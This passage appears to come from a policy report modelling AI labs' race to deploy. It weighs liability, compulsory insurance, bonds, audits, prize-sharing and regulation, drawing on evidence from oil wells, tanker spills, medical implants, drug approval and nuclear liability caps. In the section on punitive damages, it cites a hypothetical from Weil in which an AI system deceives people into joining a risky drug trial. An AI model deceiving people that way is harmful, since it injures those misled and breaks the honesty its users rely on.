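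The competitor clauses are good evidence for the first explanation. Anthropic's policy explicitly makes one of its promises depend on the company's lead, and Anthropic named competition as a reason for dropping its pledge to pause. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf 2026) argues that a race for market share and investors' money is likely to lead to the worst outcomes. Travis Kalanick, Uber's chief executive in 2016, called self-driving technology "existential" for his company.

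A firm could also blame competition for a decision it would have made anyway because it wanted the profit or thought its product was safe. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some training without waiting for every rival to do the same, which the simplest racing models don't predict. But both steps may have set the firms back so little that even a racing firm would accept them.

California's suspension of Cruise's permits provides a rough natural experiment, because Cruise was Waymo's main rival in San Francisco. If Waymo had been hurrying mainly to stay ahead of Cruise, it might have slowed down afterward. Instead, its paid rides across all cities rose from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 150,000 in October. This increase is consistent with Waymo becoming more confident in its cars, but Waymo may also have been taking Cruise's former customers, and Tesla and Amazon's Zoox were preparing competing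 services.

The two explanations also overlap. Anthropic argues that if it fell behind, the world would lose a responsible developer's safety research. If a firm believes this, competition and that belief together set its pace, and removing either might slow it down.

To separate the effect of competition from that of beliefs about benefits and safety, researchers need a case where one changes and the other doesn't. For example, a court order or a chip shortage might delay a leading developer by six months without anyone learning anything new about safety. If the other developers then slow down, competition had been driving them. If they keep their speed, their beliefs are a better explanation. New evidence of danger that leaves every firm's market position unchanged would test the effect of beliefs.

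Support for a common rule is also informative, but less so when it comes from the leader. Karpf notes that Anthropic was ahead when Amodei called for slower progress, and a rule that slowed everyone might preserve its lead. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX also responded favorably. Support from firms that are behind is more informative, provided they still support an actual limit once they see its details. The White House Accord, which both companies signed, is voluntary, so it doesn't test whether they would.

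Anthropic's own delay could soon provide a test. Nolan reports that the company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January. Its decision would be informative if a rival had just released a stronger model and Anthropic's security still fell short of its own goals. Suppose Anthropic would then resume training with 80% probability if its pace depends on competition, but only 30% if its pace depends on its beliefs about safety. Someone who found the two explanations equally likely should raise the probability of the competition explanation to about 73% if Anthropic resumed, and lower it to about 22% if it waited. Outsiders could draw either conclusion only if Anthropic published its goals before deciding.

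## Measuring what past policy tools changed

A new law or court ruling sometimes changes only one term of the model. Economists have studied several such changes in other industries by comparing firms that a rule affected with similar firms that it did not. Most of these laws and rulings changed either q, the chance that a court holds the firm liable, or A, what the firm has to lose.

### Making oil producers post a bond

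The owner of an oil well is supposed to plug it when production ends, so that it doesn't contaminate groundwater. Small producers in Texas could escape this cost by going bankrupt, which made them judgment-proof. A 2001 law required every producer to post a bond, usually bought from an insurer that would pay the state if the producer abandoned its wells. The House Research Organization's *Amending financial security requirements for oil and gas well operators* (2003) gives the amounts as $25,000 for up to ten wells, $50,000 for up to 99 and $250,000 for 100 or more. The law therefore raised A for the smallest firms. It also made them pay part of their expected loss in advance, because insurers charged more to firms with poor safety records.

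Each firm needed a bond when it renewed its yearly license, between March 2002 and February 2003. Because the state had assigned the renewal months, *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) could compare firms that already needed a bond with similar firms that did not yet. It also compared Texas producers with producers in Louisiana, which had no such change. The table shows the share of Texas producers that left the industry each year, with each year starting in March.

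| Size of producer | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

Output from the smallest 80% of firms fell by about 5%, but most of the oil and gas they gave up went to larger firms with better environmental records. Among the smallest 60% of firms, 12.8% of the most productive leases changed hands that year, compared with 3.9% in surrounding years. Some high-cost production ended altogether, though that production may have done more harm than it was worth.

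Boomhower found large environmental gains. Departing firms abandoned 65% fewer wells per lease, violations of water-protection rules fell by 22–24%, and blowouts (uncontrolled releases from a well) fell by 69%, or by 51% relative to Louisiana. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) notes that violations fell among small drillers and hardly changed among large ones, as expected if the bond caused the drop. The evidence on blowouts is weaker because half of the records don't reliably identify the firm, so the fall may include large firms that the law barely affected.

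The bonds had these effects although they covered little of the harm. Boomhower roughly estimates that one abandoned well does $119,900 of damage, nearly five times the bond for a firm with ten wells. The bonds probably worked anyway because insurers could turn away firms with bad records or charge them more than their wells were worth.

Small producers bore most of the cost. By 2003, their supporters in the legislature argued that many of these producers could not find a bond at a reasonable price, and proposed letting firms with clean records pay a small yearly fee instead. Opponents replied that the fee would cover less than a quarter of the cost of plugging one well.

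Firms can also get around a bond that is too small. *Managing Environmental Liability* found that required bonds were less than the average cost of plugging an abandoned well in 11 of 13 states. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) found that wells with little revenue left tend to pass to firms with lower revenue, which produce about as much from them but are less likely to plug them. In Texas, the number of abandoned wells fell from 18,000 in 2002 to 7,000 in 2010, then rose to 9,715 by 2015, according to Graves Dougherty Hearon & Moody's *RRC Sunset Review Part III*.

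### Protecting parent companies from cleanup costs

The US Supreme Court's 1998 ruling in *United States v. Bestfoods* changed A in the opposite direction. American law makes companies pay to clean up the toxic sites they create, at an average cost of $43m. Before the ruling, if a subsidiary couldn't pay, courts in some regions made its parent company pay if the parent controlled it or could have. The Supreme Court held that a parent is liable only if it ran the polluting site itself or abused the legal separation between the companies.

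Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared plants in regions where the ruling changed the law with plants in regions that already protected parent companies. About half of the plants were in each group. They also held the parent company and the chemical constant, so they could compare plants with the same owner.

Over the next five years, the newly protected plants released 5–9% more toxic waste into the ground and made 15–17% fewer pollution-reducing changes to their production processes. Their output and employment did not measurably change. Shareholders gained, as shares of the most exposed parent companies rose about 1% more than expected around the date of the court hearing.

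The average increase of 5–9% understates how strongly some firms responded. The ruling made no difference to subsidiaries that could pay their own bills, and the increase came mainly from less solvent ones. It also came from companies whose executives gained most from a volatile share price, which supports the earlier argument that stock options weaken an executive's reasons for caution. But the fall in pollution control is small in absolute terms. Plants reported process changes for only about 5% of their chemicals in a typical year, so a 16% fall is less than one percentage point. The plants also reported their own emissions, and the harm from a pound of waste depends on where it goes.

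A later study of chemical companies linked each extra layer of subsidiaries to 39% more toxic emissions (described in the Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries*). This is weaker evidence than the court ruling provides, because a company that expects to pollute heavily has a reason to add layers.

### Oil tankers after the Exxon Valdez

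In March 1989, the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled more than 11 million gallons of oil. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 raised the loss shipowners expected to bear from a spill by making them liable for up to $10m or $1,200 per gross ton, whichever was more, with no limit in cases of gross negligence. The Act also required tankers to have double hulls, which keep oil in after many accidents even if the owner can't pay damages and isn't worried about being sued.

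Higher liability for oil spills took effect almost immediately, while the phase-out of single-hull tankers began only in 1995 and ran until 2015. The National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998) counted 18 spills of more than a million gallons in US waters from 1973 to 1990, and none from 1991 to 1995. It concluded that double hulls could not explain the improvement, because few of the rules on them had taken effect by then.

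Luck is also an unlikely explanation. If such spills had continued at one a year, the chance of five years without any would have been under 1%. Even if the rate had already halved by 1990, the chance would have been only 8%. But ports were also inspecting more ships, and oil companies were checking tankers more strictly before hiring them. Liability may have prompted some of this, since a company that might have to pay for a spill has a reason to choose its ships carefully.

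In *OPA 90’s impact at reducing oil spills*, Homan and Steiner (2008) used data from 1976 to 2004 to try to separate the effects of the Act's two parts. After accounting for oil traffic, oil prices and the number and size of tankers, they found that the yearly number of spills over 10,000 gallons was 63% lower from 1991 onward, apart from any effect of double hulls. Double hulls reduced large spills further in the yearly data, but that effect disappeared in the quarterly data.

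The 63% is too high as an estimate of liability's effect, because it includes the effects of new inspections and of anything else that changed in 1991. Homan and Steiner had no comparison group of ships outside the United States, and spills were already falling before the Act.

The evidence on double hulls is more direct. Engineers working for the National Research Council calculated that double hulls would prevent four out of five spills from collisions and groundings, and reduce the oil lost in such accidents by two-thirds. These accidents caused about 70% of the oil spilled, so the total would fall by a little under half. Later accident records roughly match this estimate for tankers. *The effectiveness of double hulls in reducing vessel-accident oil spillage* (Yip, Talley and Jin, 2011) found that double hulls reduced the size of spills by 62% for tankers but only 20% for barges. Double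 hulls may still not have been worth their cost, since *The Economics of Double-Hulled Tankers* (Brown and Savage, 1996) concluded that the ships' extra costs exceeded the damage they would prevent from spills.

Liability also gave shipowners a reason to hide their assets. Before the Act passed, tanker owners warned Congress that cargoes would move from large, responsible companies to companies that owned a single ship and little else. The Oil & Gas Journal's *U.S. OIL SPILL LAW TO CAUSE GROWING TANKER PROBLEM* reported soon afterward that owners were looking for ways to shield themselves from liability, some of which could make spills more likely.

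### When liability drives suppliers away

Greater liability can also stop firms from doing useful work. In 1990 Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after its products failed. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer and could afford to pay. Other suppliers saw that they earned little from implants and could lose far more in similar lawsuits, so many stopped selling to implant makers. In the model's terms, q rose sharply for firms with a large A and a small G.

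Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They excluded jaw and breast implants, which had themselves failed. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36% relative to the others. American firms cut back more than foreign firms, which could more easily buy polymers outside the United States, so the loss of polymer suppliers explains the decline better than a general loss of interest in implants.

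Galasso and Luo estimate that losing the devices cost at least $4.1bn a year. They don't subtract the injuries that some of those devices would have caused, so the net cost could be much lower. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing or making the implants. Patenting recovered four to five years later, though a recovery that slow could have had other causes.

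Two earlier studies found the opposite effect on average. Companies that paid more for liability insurance also spent more on research, and states that reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice suits saw fewer new device patents. Fear of lawsuits can make safer designs more valuable. Galasso and Luo's later paper, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2024), found signs that lawsuits push firms toward safer devices. It also found that lawsuits reduced the number of new products in the affected categories, but it found no slowdown in patenting.

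Their implant study names AI as a field where suppliers might withdraw in the same way, because the harms are hard to predict and many of the innovators are small firms that could go bankrupt. Gans also cites the fall in implant patents as a warning about regulating AI. A developer that sells one general model to thousands of businesses is in much the same position as the polymer suppliers, and might cut off medical start-ups while keeping its other customers. This would reduce its expected damages but not the danger from the systems it runs itself.

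### Approval before sale

Before 1962, an American company could sell a new drug unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected to its safety within a fixed period. Congress changed this after thalidomide, a sedative sold mainly in other countries, caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies. Under the 1962 drug amendments, a company had to show in controlled trials that a drug worked and wait for the FDA's approval before selling it. Such a rule makes firms wait regardless of how much they would gain by selling now or how little they expect to pay for harm.

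In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman estimated how the number of new drugs varied with market size before 1962, then used this to forecast how many would have appeared without that year's amendments. The number of new drugs fell from about 40 a year to about 16, and he attributed the whole gap to the law. He found little offsetting gain from keeping ineffective drugs off the market, and estimated that the net cost to patients was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on the $5bn they spent on drugs each year.

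Comparing countries is a better test of Peltzman's forecast, since drug research might have become harder everywhere. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain, which had looser rules. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. American regulation may therefore have doubled the cost of a new drug, but a larger part of the decline happened without it.

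Peltzman's count also gives a minor variation on an old drug the same weight as a breakthrough, and critics argued that the number of important new drugs had fallen much less. The FDA's review of drugs already on sale in 1962 casts doubt on his view that ineffective drugs were a minor problem. By 1984 the agency had found 1,051 of 3,443 products (31%) ineffective, though this doesn't show how much patients had spent on them.

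The burden fell unevenly, as it did in Texas. *Regulation and Firm Size* (Thomas, 1990) found that FDA rules greatly reduced research productivity at small firms. Large firms suffered less and gained sales because competition weakened.

A study like Peltzman's can also miss the main benefit of a rule against tail risks. The middle of his range is a cost of $375m a year. The rule would be worth that if it removed a 1% yearly chance of a $37.5bn disaster. But even without the rule, there would have been a 92% chance of no such disaster in the eight years after 1962. Lost drugs show up in the data every year, while a prevented disaster usually doesn't show up at all. (Thalidomide itself is a poor argument for the new rule, because an FDA reviewer had already kept it off the American market under the old one.)

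### Capping liability so that plants get built

Congress did the opposite for nuclear power, reducing what firms could lose so that they would build plants. In 1957, a government study estimated that the worst reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and do $7bn of property damage. Insurers would cover only $60m per plant, and companies were unwilling to risk everything they owned on a new technology. The Price-Anderson Act, passed that year, added $500m of government cover and capped total liability at $560m, or 8% of the worst-case property damage.

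The cap lowered the most a firm could have to pay, but later changes made payment more certain and shifted the cost to the industry. After a serious accident, reactor owners give up some of their legal defenses, which raises q. Each site now carries $500m of insurance. If that runs out, every reactor owner in the country must contribute up to about $166m per reactor, roughly $16bn in total. Each owner therefore has a financial reason to care about the safety of other owners' reactors, an incentive competing firms seldom have.

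Nobody has measured how many plants the Price-Anderson Act caused companies to build, because it covered the whole industry at once and left no comparison group. The best evidence comes from a lawsuit over two plants that Duke Power was building in the 1970s. A federal court found that the company probably would not have finished them without the Act, and the Supreme Court accepted this finding in 1978 when it upheld the Act's cap on liability for nuclear accidents. However, Duke Power had a strong incentive to say it needed the cap, because it benefited from it.

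The cap is a subsidy because someone else bears any loss above it. The subsidy's yearly value per reactor is the annual chance of a very large accident multiplied by the loss above the cap. Suppose such an accident costs $190bn, roughly the Japanese government's 2016 estimate for the Fukushima disaster. With a cap of $16bn, others would bear $174bn.

| Yearly chance of such an accident | Subsidy per reactor per year |
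|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $17.4m |
| 1 in 100,000 | $1.7m |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $0.17m |

Published estimates cover much of this range. Dubin and Rothwell (1990) inferred the chance of a large accident from insurers' premiums for smaller ones, and estimated the subsidy at about $22m per reactor per year. Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) reworked the calculation and got $2.3m. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office put it at about $0.6m, less than 1% of the cost of nuclear electricity. The highest figure is about 37 times the lowest, despite decades of experience with reactors, mainly because premiums and accident records provide so little information about the worst accidents.

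Even if the estimated subsidy is small, the cap could still weaken an owner's incentive to prevent the largest accidents. The government relies on safety licensing to make up for this. Congress could accept the cap more easily because a regulator already decided whether a plant could run.

### A loss that has never occurred

These studies measured common events, such as abandoned wells, spills and patents. Texas had recorded more than 500 blowouts since 1990, so insurers could learn which producers were dangerous and charge them more. Insurers have no such record for AI disasters. They could charge developers for the risk, but would struggle to tell which ones deserved a discount.

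Insurance may also cover too small a loss to make a firm delay deployment. Suppose a law required the firm in the worked case to carry $20bn of insurance, about the most that Trout expects insurers to cover, on top of the $50bn it has to lose. Even if the premium fell exactly in line with the risk, a year of safety work would save the firm 0.75% of $70bn, or about $0.53bn. Waiting would cost it $1bn, so it would still deploy now.

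Double-hull requirements and drug approval do not depend on what the firm can pay, so they are better models for a loss larger than the firm could cover. Both require knowing what makes the product safer. Engineers could calculate from a ship's design how much oil a second hull would keep from spilling, and drug companies can test a product on volunteers. Even a drug trial reveals little about rare dangers. If none of 3,000 patients suffers a particular side effect, the trial shows with 95% confidence only that the risk is below about one in 1,000. A regulator that approved AI systems would face the same limit.

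Whether these results apply to catastrophes depends on whether small and large disasters have the same causes, as in Trout's argument about extinction. After each small incident, investigators could start to find out by asking whether the same fault in a stronger system could have caused a much larger loss.

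## Comparing policies for AI

An analyst can use the model to judge a policy proposal by identifying which term the policy changes, recomputing the firm's decision, and checking how rivals would respond. The last step is needed because a policy that works on a firm without rivals can stop working once a rival appears.

### Finishing the worked case

In the worked case, a firm with an equally strong rival gains $4bn by not waiting a year, $3bn of it from a better chance of winning the prize. Each firm has $50bn to lose, so waiting saves it only $0.375bn.

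A law could require each firm to prove that it could pay for $200bn of harm, which would mean buying $150bn of insurance. This would raise A, the amount the firm has to lose. If the premium matches the risk, waiting would then save the firm 0.75% of $200bn, or $1.5bn. A second policy would split the prize equally, whoever leads, which removes the contest and brings the gain from not waiting back down to $1bn.

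| Situation | Saving from waiting | Gain from not waiting | Firm's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival, compulsory cover | $1.5bn | $1bn | Wait |
| Rival, no policy | $0.375bn | $4bn | Deploy now |
| Rival, compulsory cover | $1.5bn | $4bn | Deploy now |
| Rival, contest removed | $0.375bn | $1bn | Deploy now |
| Rival, both policies | $1.5bn | $1bn | Wait |

When there is a rival, the two policies succeed only together, so an analyst who tested them one at a time would reject both.

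Compulsory cover could also win firms' support for a rule that makes them both wait, even if the cover itself fails to slow the race. Both firms would oppose such a rule without cover, but with it, each is about $0.9bn worse off if both deploy now than if both wait. This figure counts the higher premium and the firm's own $50bn loss if the rival's system causes the disaster.

### Punitive damages for near misses

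Insurance pays only when the buyer is liable. Weil and Arnold (2025) point out in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that without liability, insurance probably won't make companies bear their costs. If the firm in the worked case has only a one-half chance of being held liable, then with $200bn of cover, waiting saves it only $0.75bn, so it deploys even without a rival.

The law professor Gabriel Weil wants to raise that chance through strict liability. Because no firm could pay for the largest disasters, he proposes punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) imagines an AI system that deceives people into joining a risky drug trial, in which 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. If the court finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of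 a $1tn catastrophe, the expected loss from that risk is $2bn, so each victim receives another $20m in punitive damages.

That award covers the whole expected loss only if such a deployment always ends in a near miss and a successful lawsuit. If one in ten deployments does, the developer expects to pay $0.2bn for imposing a $2bn risk. In the worked case, the firm couldn't pay $450bn of the harm, so the award would be $4.5bn if it deployed now and $1.1bn after a year of safety work. If the firm has no rival, the prospect of these awards makes it wait when the chance of a near miss is at least 19%.

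Courts could correct for the rarity of near misses by awarding higher damages when one occurs. But if the chance of a near miss is below 9%, the corrected award exceeds the firm's $50bn, and the firm is judgment-proof again. Weil accepts that his scheme works badly when warning shots are unlikely. Even a perfectly set award, like full liability, would not stop a firm that has a rival.

The scheme would also need new law. American courts usually require malice or recklessness for punitive damages and dislike awards that are many times the actual harm, and the award in the example is 200 times the harm. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of his proposal, adds that there is no precedent for basing damages on harm that never happened, so legislation is the more likely route. In the discussion below it, Weil agrees that firms might learn to prevent the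 small accidents without reducing the large risk. He would therefore tie the damages to how far precautions against the small accidents also reduce the large risk.

Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that strict liability could leave the people it protects worse off if the safety gain is smaller than the rise in what they pay to insure against injury.

### Compulsory cover when insurers are leaving

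State regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI losses from corporate policies, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). A standard exclusion for generative AI took effect in January 2026. One insurer's proposed wording rules out claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Insurers might not use every exclusion they have secured, and AIG says it has no current plans to use them.

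Specialist insurers sell AI cover, but CSIS puts their limits at $25m to $50m per customer. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300m of cover, or 0.15% of the $200bn in the worked case. Insurers normally rely on their customers' losses being independent, but a flaw in one popular model could produce thousands of claims at once.

These exclusions don't deter the firm in the worked case, which had no insurance to lose. They matter more to ordinary businesses, which may stop using AI if they can't insure it. CSIS warns that this would slow American adoption while China supports AI insurance to speed up its own.

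If a law requires developers to carry insurance that nobody sells, it amounts to a ban. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, replies that insurers have priced new risks before, including satellites with no record of losses, by charging more when they had little evidence. If a developer must slow down because it can't afford the premium, he thinks the policy is working as intended. This is fair if the premium reflects the danger, but insurers may charge a high premium only because they know little about the risk.

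Insurers can also be judgment-proof, so their premiums won't reflect the largest losses. Weil would therefore limit compulsory cover to losses that insurers can pay. He suggests *shared residual liability*, under which every leading developer pays part of the damages from any catastrophe that one of them causes, as nuclear reactor owners do for accidents.

Making other developers help pay for a disaster would compensate more victims, but it may not deter the firm that causes it. If ten other developers paid $15bn each, victims would receive $200bn, but the firm at fault would lose only its own $50bn. The other developers would have a reason to monitor that firm, but no obvious power to stop it.

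Trout proposes an insurer that could. He favors mandating insurance only for catastrophic risks, in a way that leads to one specialized insurer. Ideally this would be a mutual, which the developers would own together and which could charge dangerous members more or refuse to cover them. Trout would also forbid developers from relying only on captives, which are insurers owned by the company they insure. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly explored captives, but a captive holds the company's own money, so A stays the same.

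A deposit could deter rushed deployment with far less money than insurance. David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* proposes that a developer place money in escrow and forfeit it for deploying without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster follows. In the worked case, hurrying is worth $3.625bn ($4bn minus $0.375bn) to a firm with a rival. If certification required the year of safety work, the firm would wait if it were sure to forfeit more than that amount. Deterring it through liability alone would take $533bn.

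Tan's formula gives a much larger deposit, twice each side's loss from the catastrophe, and Tan admits that nobody could post it. The formula charges the developer only if its AI fails, unlike the design described in the text. The small deposit depends on a test that shows whether a system is safe.

### Sharing the prize

Removing the contest completely would be hard. In the worked case, a policy could instead split only part of the prize and require more cover.

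| Part of the prize that firms split equally | Harm each firm must be able to pay for |
|---|---|
| None | $533bn |
| Half | $333bn |
| Five-sixths | $200bn |
| All | $133bn |

In Tan's model, liability and prize-sharing are also complements. With a 10% chance of catastrophe, a $500bn loss to each side and a $10bn deployment cost, sharing alone leads to the socially best decision only if the loser gets at least 45% of the prize.

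One way to share the gains from AI is a *windfall clause*, a promise firms make in advance to donate part of any extremely large profits from AI to good causes. Bova and colleagues add such a clause to the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. The donation makes winning less valuable compared with losing, which has the same effect as lower enmity between the teams.

In the earlier example, a team leads by 0.3 with enmity of 1, and therefore chooses a safety level of only 0.3. If the teams pledge 75% of the prize and value a donated dollar at 80 cents, the leader chooses complete safety instead. Its expected payoff rises from 0.3 to 0.85, and a loser's rises from 0 to 0.6, so everyone gains by signing.

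If the teams value a donated dollar at only 10 cents, safety rises only to 0.39 and the leader's payoff falls to 0.13, so the leader would refuse to join. Bova and colleagues find that firms gain from joining under a wide range of conditions, especially in the most dangerous races, but this depends on letting firms support causes they care about. They suggest a clause that takes effect only when every competitor has signed. A harder problem is that the winner might become powerful enough to ignore its promise to donate.

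### What audits can change

On 29 September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Each company promised internal safety controls, a team to check that they work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee to oversee the results. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to have the teams and auditors in place by 31 December. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI.

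Audits mainly change p₀, the risk of deploying now. Suppose an audit finds flaws that the firm can fix at once, lowering the risk from 1% to 0.6%, while a year's work would still bring it to 0.25%. Waiting would then save society $1.75bn but cost it $2bn, so it is better for society if the firm deploys now, as it wants to. A good audit can therefore reduce the need for delay.

Firms may respond to greater safety by going faster. In Gan's scenario of three racing labs, raising every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% of its computing power lowers the probability of catastrophe only from 75% to 53.6%. Because more safety makes speed less dangerous, labs raise their research share from 50% to 75%. Adding a common rule on speed would lower the probability to 4.1%.

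A fall of 21 points is still large, though the accord does not require five times as much safety work. The calculation may also exaggerate how much labs speed up. Labs in Gan's model put 25% of their computing power into safety and 75% into research, leaving none for customers, because their payoff excludes customer revenue. Real labs need that revenue, so they would probably speed up less, which would offset less of the safety gain.

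The choice of auditor also matters. Weil compares auditors hired by developers to the credit-rating agencies that competed for business by giving lenient ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. His alternative resembles Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing organization. Fire insurers backed it in 1894 because they would have to pay if a dangerous electrical product burned down a building.

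Published audits could also help rivals trust each other, as openness does in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results, so it may do little to build that trust.

### Limits that bind every competitor

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares three proposals before the US Congress, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of AI models and let the government block dangerous ones. The European Union already has similar powers under its AI Act, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models* (The Next Web, 2026).

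| Law or proposal | Distinctive power | Likely effect in the model |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Blocks dangerous models without binding federal safety standards | Removes the gain from deploying a model that the government blocks |
| MONITOR Act | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model | Makes rivals wait for approval too |
| SAFE AI Act, a draft | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for unintended acts against third parties, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow | Raises q and can slow the race itself |
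| EU AI Act, in force | Allows evaluations, limits on market access, and fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | Lowers the gain from breaking the rules |

Requiring approval before release resembles the rule that would have made both firms in the worked case wait. But it doesn't cover the danger from a lab's internal use of an unapproved model. Evaluators inside the company and limits on capability growth would address that danger better. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, as long as the entire dangerous period in Gan's scenario.

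The EU's fines would deter the firm in the worked case only if the firm were very large. Suppose deploying early broke the rules and the fine was certain. A firm with $50bn of turnover would pay at most $1.5bn, which would be enough to make it wait if it had no rival, but not if it had one. If it had a rival, the fine would deter it only if its turnover exceeded about $121bn. Losing access to the European market could cost the firm more than any fine.

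A government can also slow every developer by making computing power more expensive. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models this policy and finds that, when competitors are alike, a higher price makes them safer only if extra computing power raises performance faster than it raises safety. Otherwise, the higher price reduces safety more than it reduces speed.

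### Restraint, publication and public projects

A company might slow down without a law. In Gan's scenario, if one of three labs slows to the speed the common rule would require, its rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the common rule would achieve. By the model's formula, the slower lab's chance of winning the prize falls from 33% to about 1%, so few companies would volunteer.

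UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports a more hopeful result from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. In their model, if one firm can convincingly commit to safer development, its rivals should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. But in Gan's model, when one lab slows down a little, its rivals do the same only if the prize is large compared with what every lab earns anyway, and they speed up if the prize is comparatively small.

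Gan finds that publishing research can slow a race between AI labs. If every lab publishes its capability findings in full and immediately, no lab can get ahead, so the contest disappears. Each lab's research also advances all the others, so a lab that brings forward its own arrival date also brings forward the danger from the whole industry. Labs then choose the same speed as they would under a common rule.

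This result holds only if publication is immediate and complete. If labs publish after three months, a lab that makes a discovery has a three-month lead, which raises its chance of winning the prize from 33% to 39%. Labs could also keep some research private. Weil describes the opposite effect outside the group that shares. If Meta releases a model and Chinese labs learn from it, OpenAI may feel pressure to hurry. Publication can also help people who want to misuse AI, a risk that Gan's model leaves out.

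Extra resources can improve safety when there are few firms, so Dziuda suggests in UChicago News that policies could limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. The researchers also find that a cautious government AI project could lower risk by encouraging private rivals to slow down. But the project would have to stay cautious, which may be difficult if the government starts to see it as a way to beat another country.

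### What critics of these rules get right

Limiting the number of competitors protects the companies that are already ahead, and compulsory insurance can do the same. At a 1% risk, $150bn of cover costs at least $1.5bn, which a small developer can't pay. Keeping that developer off the market may be right if its system is as dangerous as the leader's. But if its system is a hundred times safer, the fair premium is $15m, and charging every developer the same premium would shut it out despite its lower risk. Small oil producers in Texas had a similar problem when they couldn't find affordable bonds.

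Gan also notes that companies meeting to set common standards may raise antitrust concerns. Regulators would need to separate agreements about safety or research speed from agreements about prices.

Delay is costly when a rule covers systems that don't need it. In the worked case, waiting a year saves $3.75bn and costs $2bn. If a rule imposes the same delay on harmless systems of equal value, society benefits only if at least 53% of the systems covered are as dangerous as the one in the worked case. A test that identifies the dangerous systems can therefore be worth more than a longer delay.

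In June 2026, President Trump signed an order for voluntary government vetting of the most advanced models before release. The draft allowed 90 days for vetting, but the final order allows 30. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) links the change to industry pushback. Newsday (2026) reports that Trump had postponed an earlier signing because he feared a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead.

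That fear has some basis in the worked case. The $3bn that a firm expects to lose to a rival is not a loss to society if the rival is at home, but if the rival is foreign, the money leaves the country. The home country then gains $5bn by deploying now and saves only $3.75bn by waiting, even if it bears the entire loss from a disaster. A government that cares only about its own citizens would therefore reject a rule that makes its own firm wait, unless a treaty made the foreign firm wait too.
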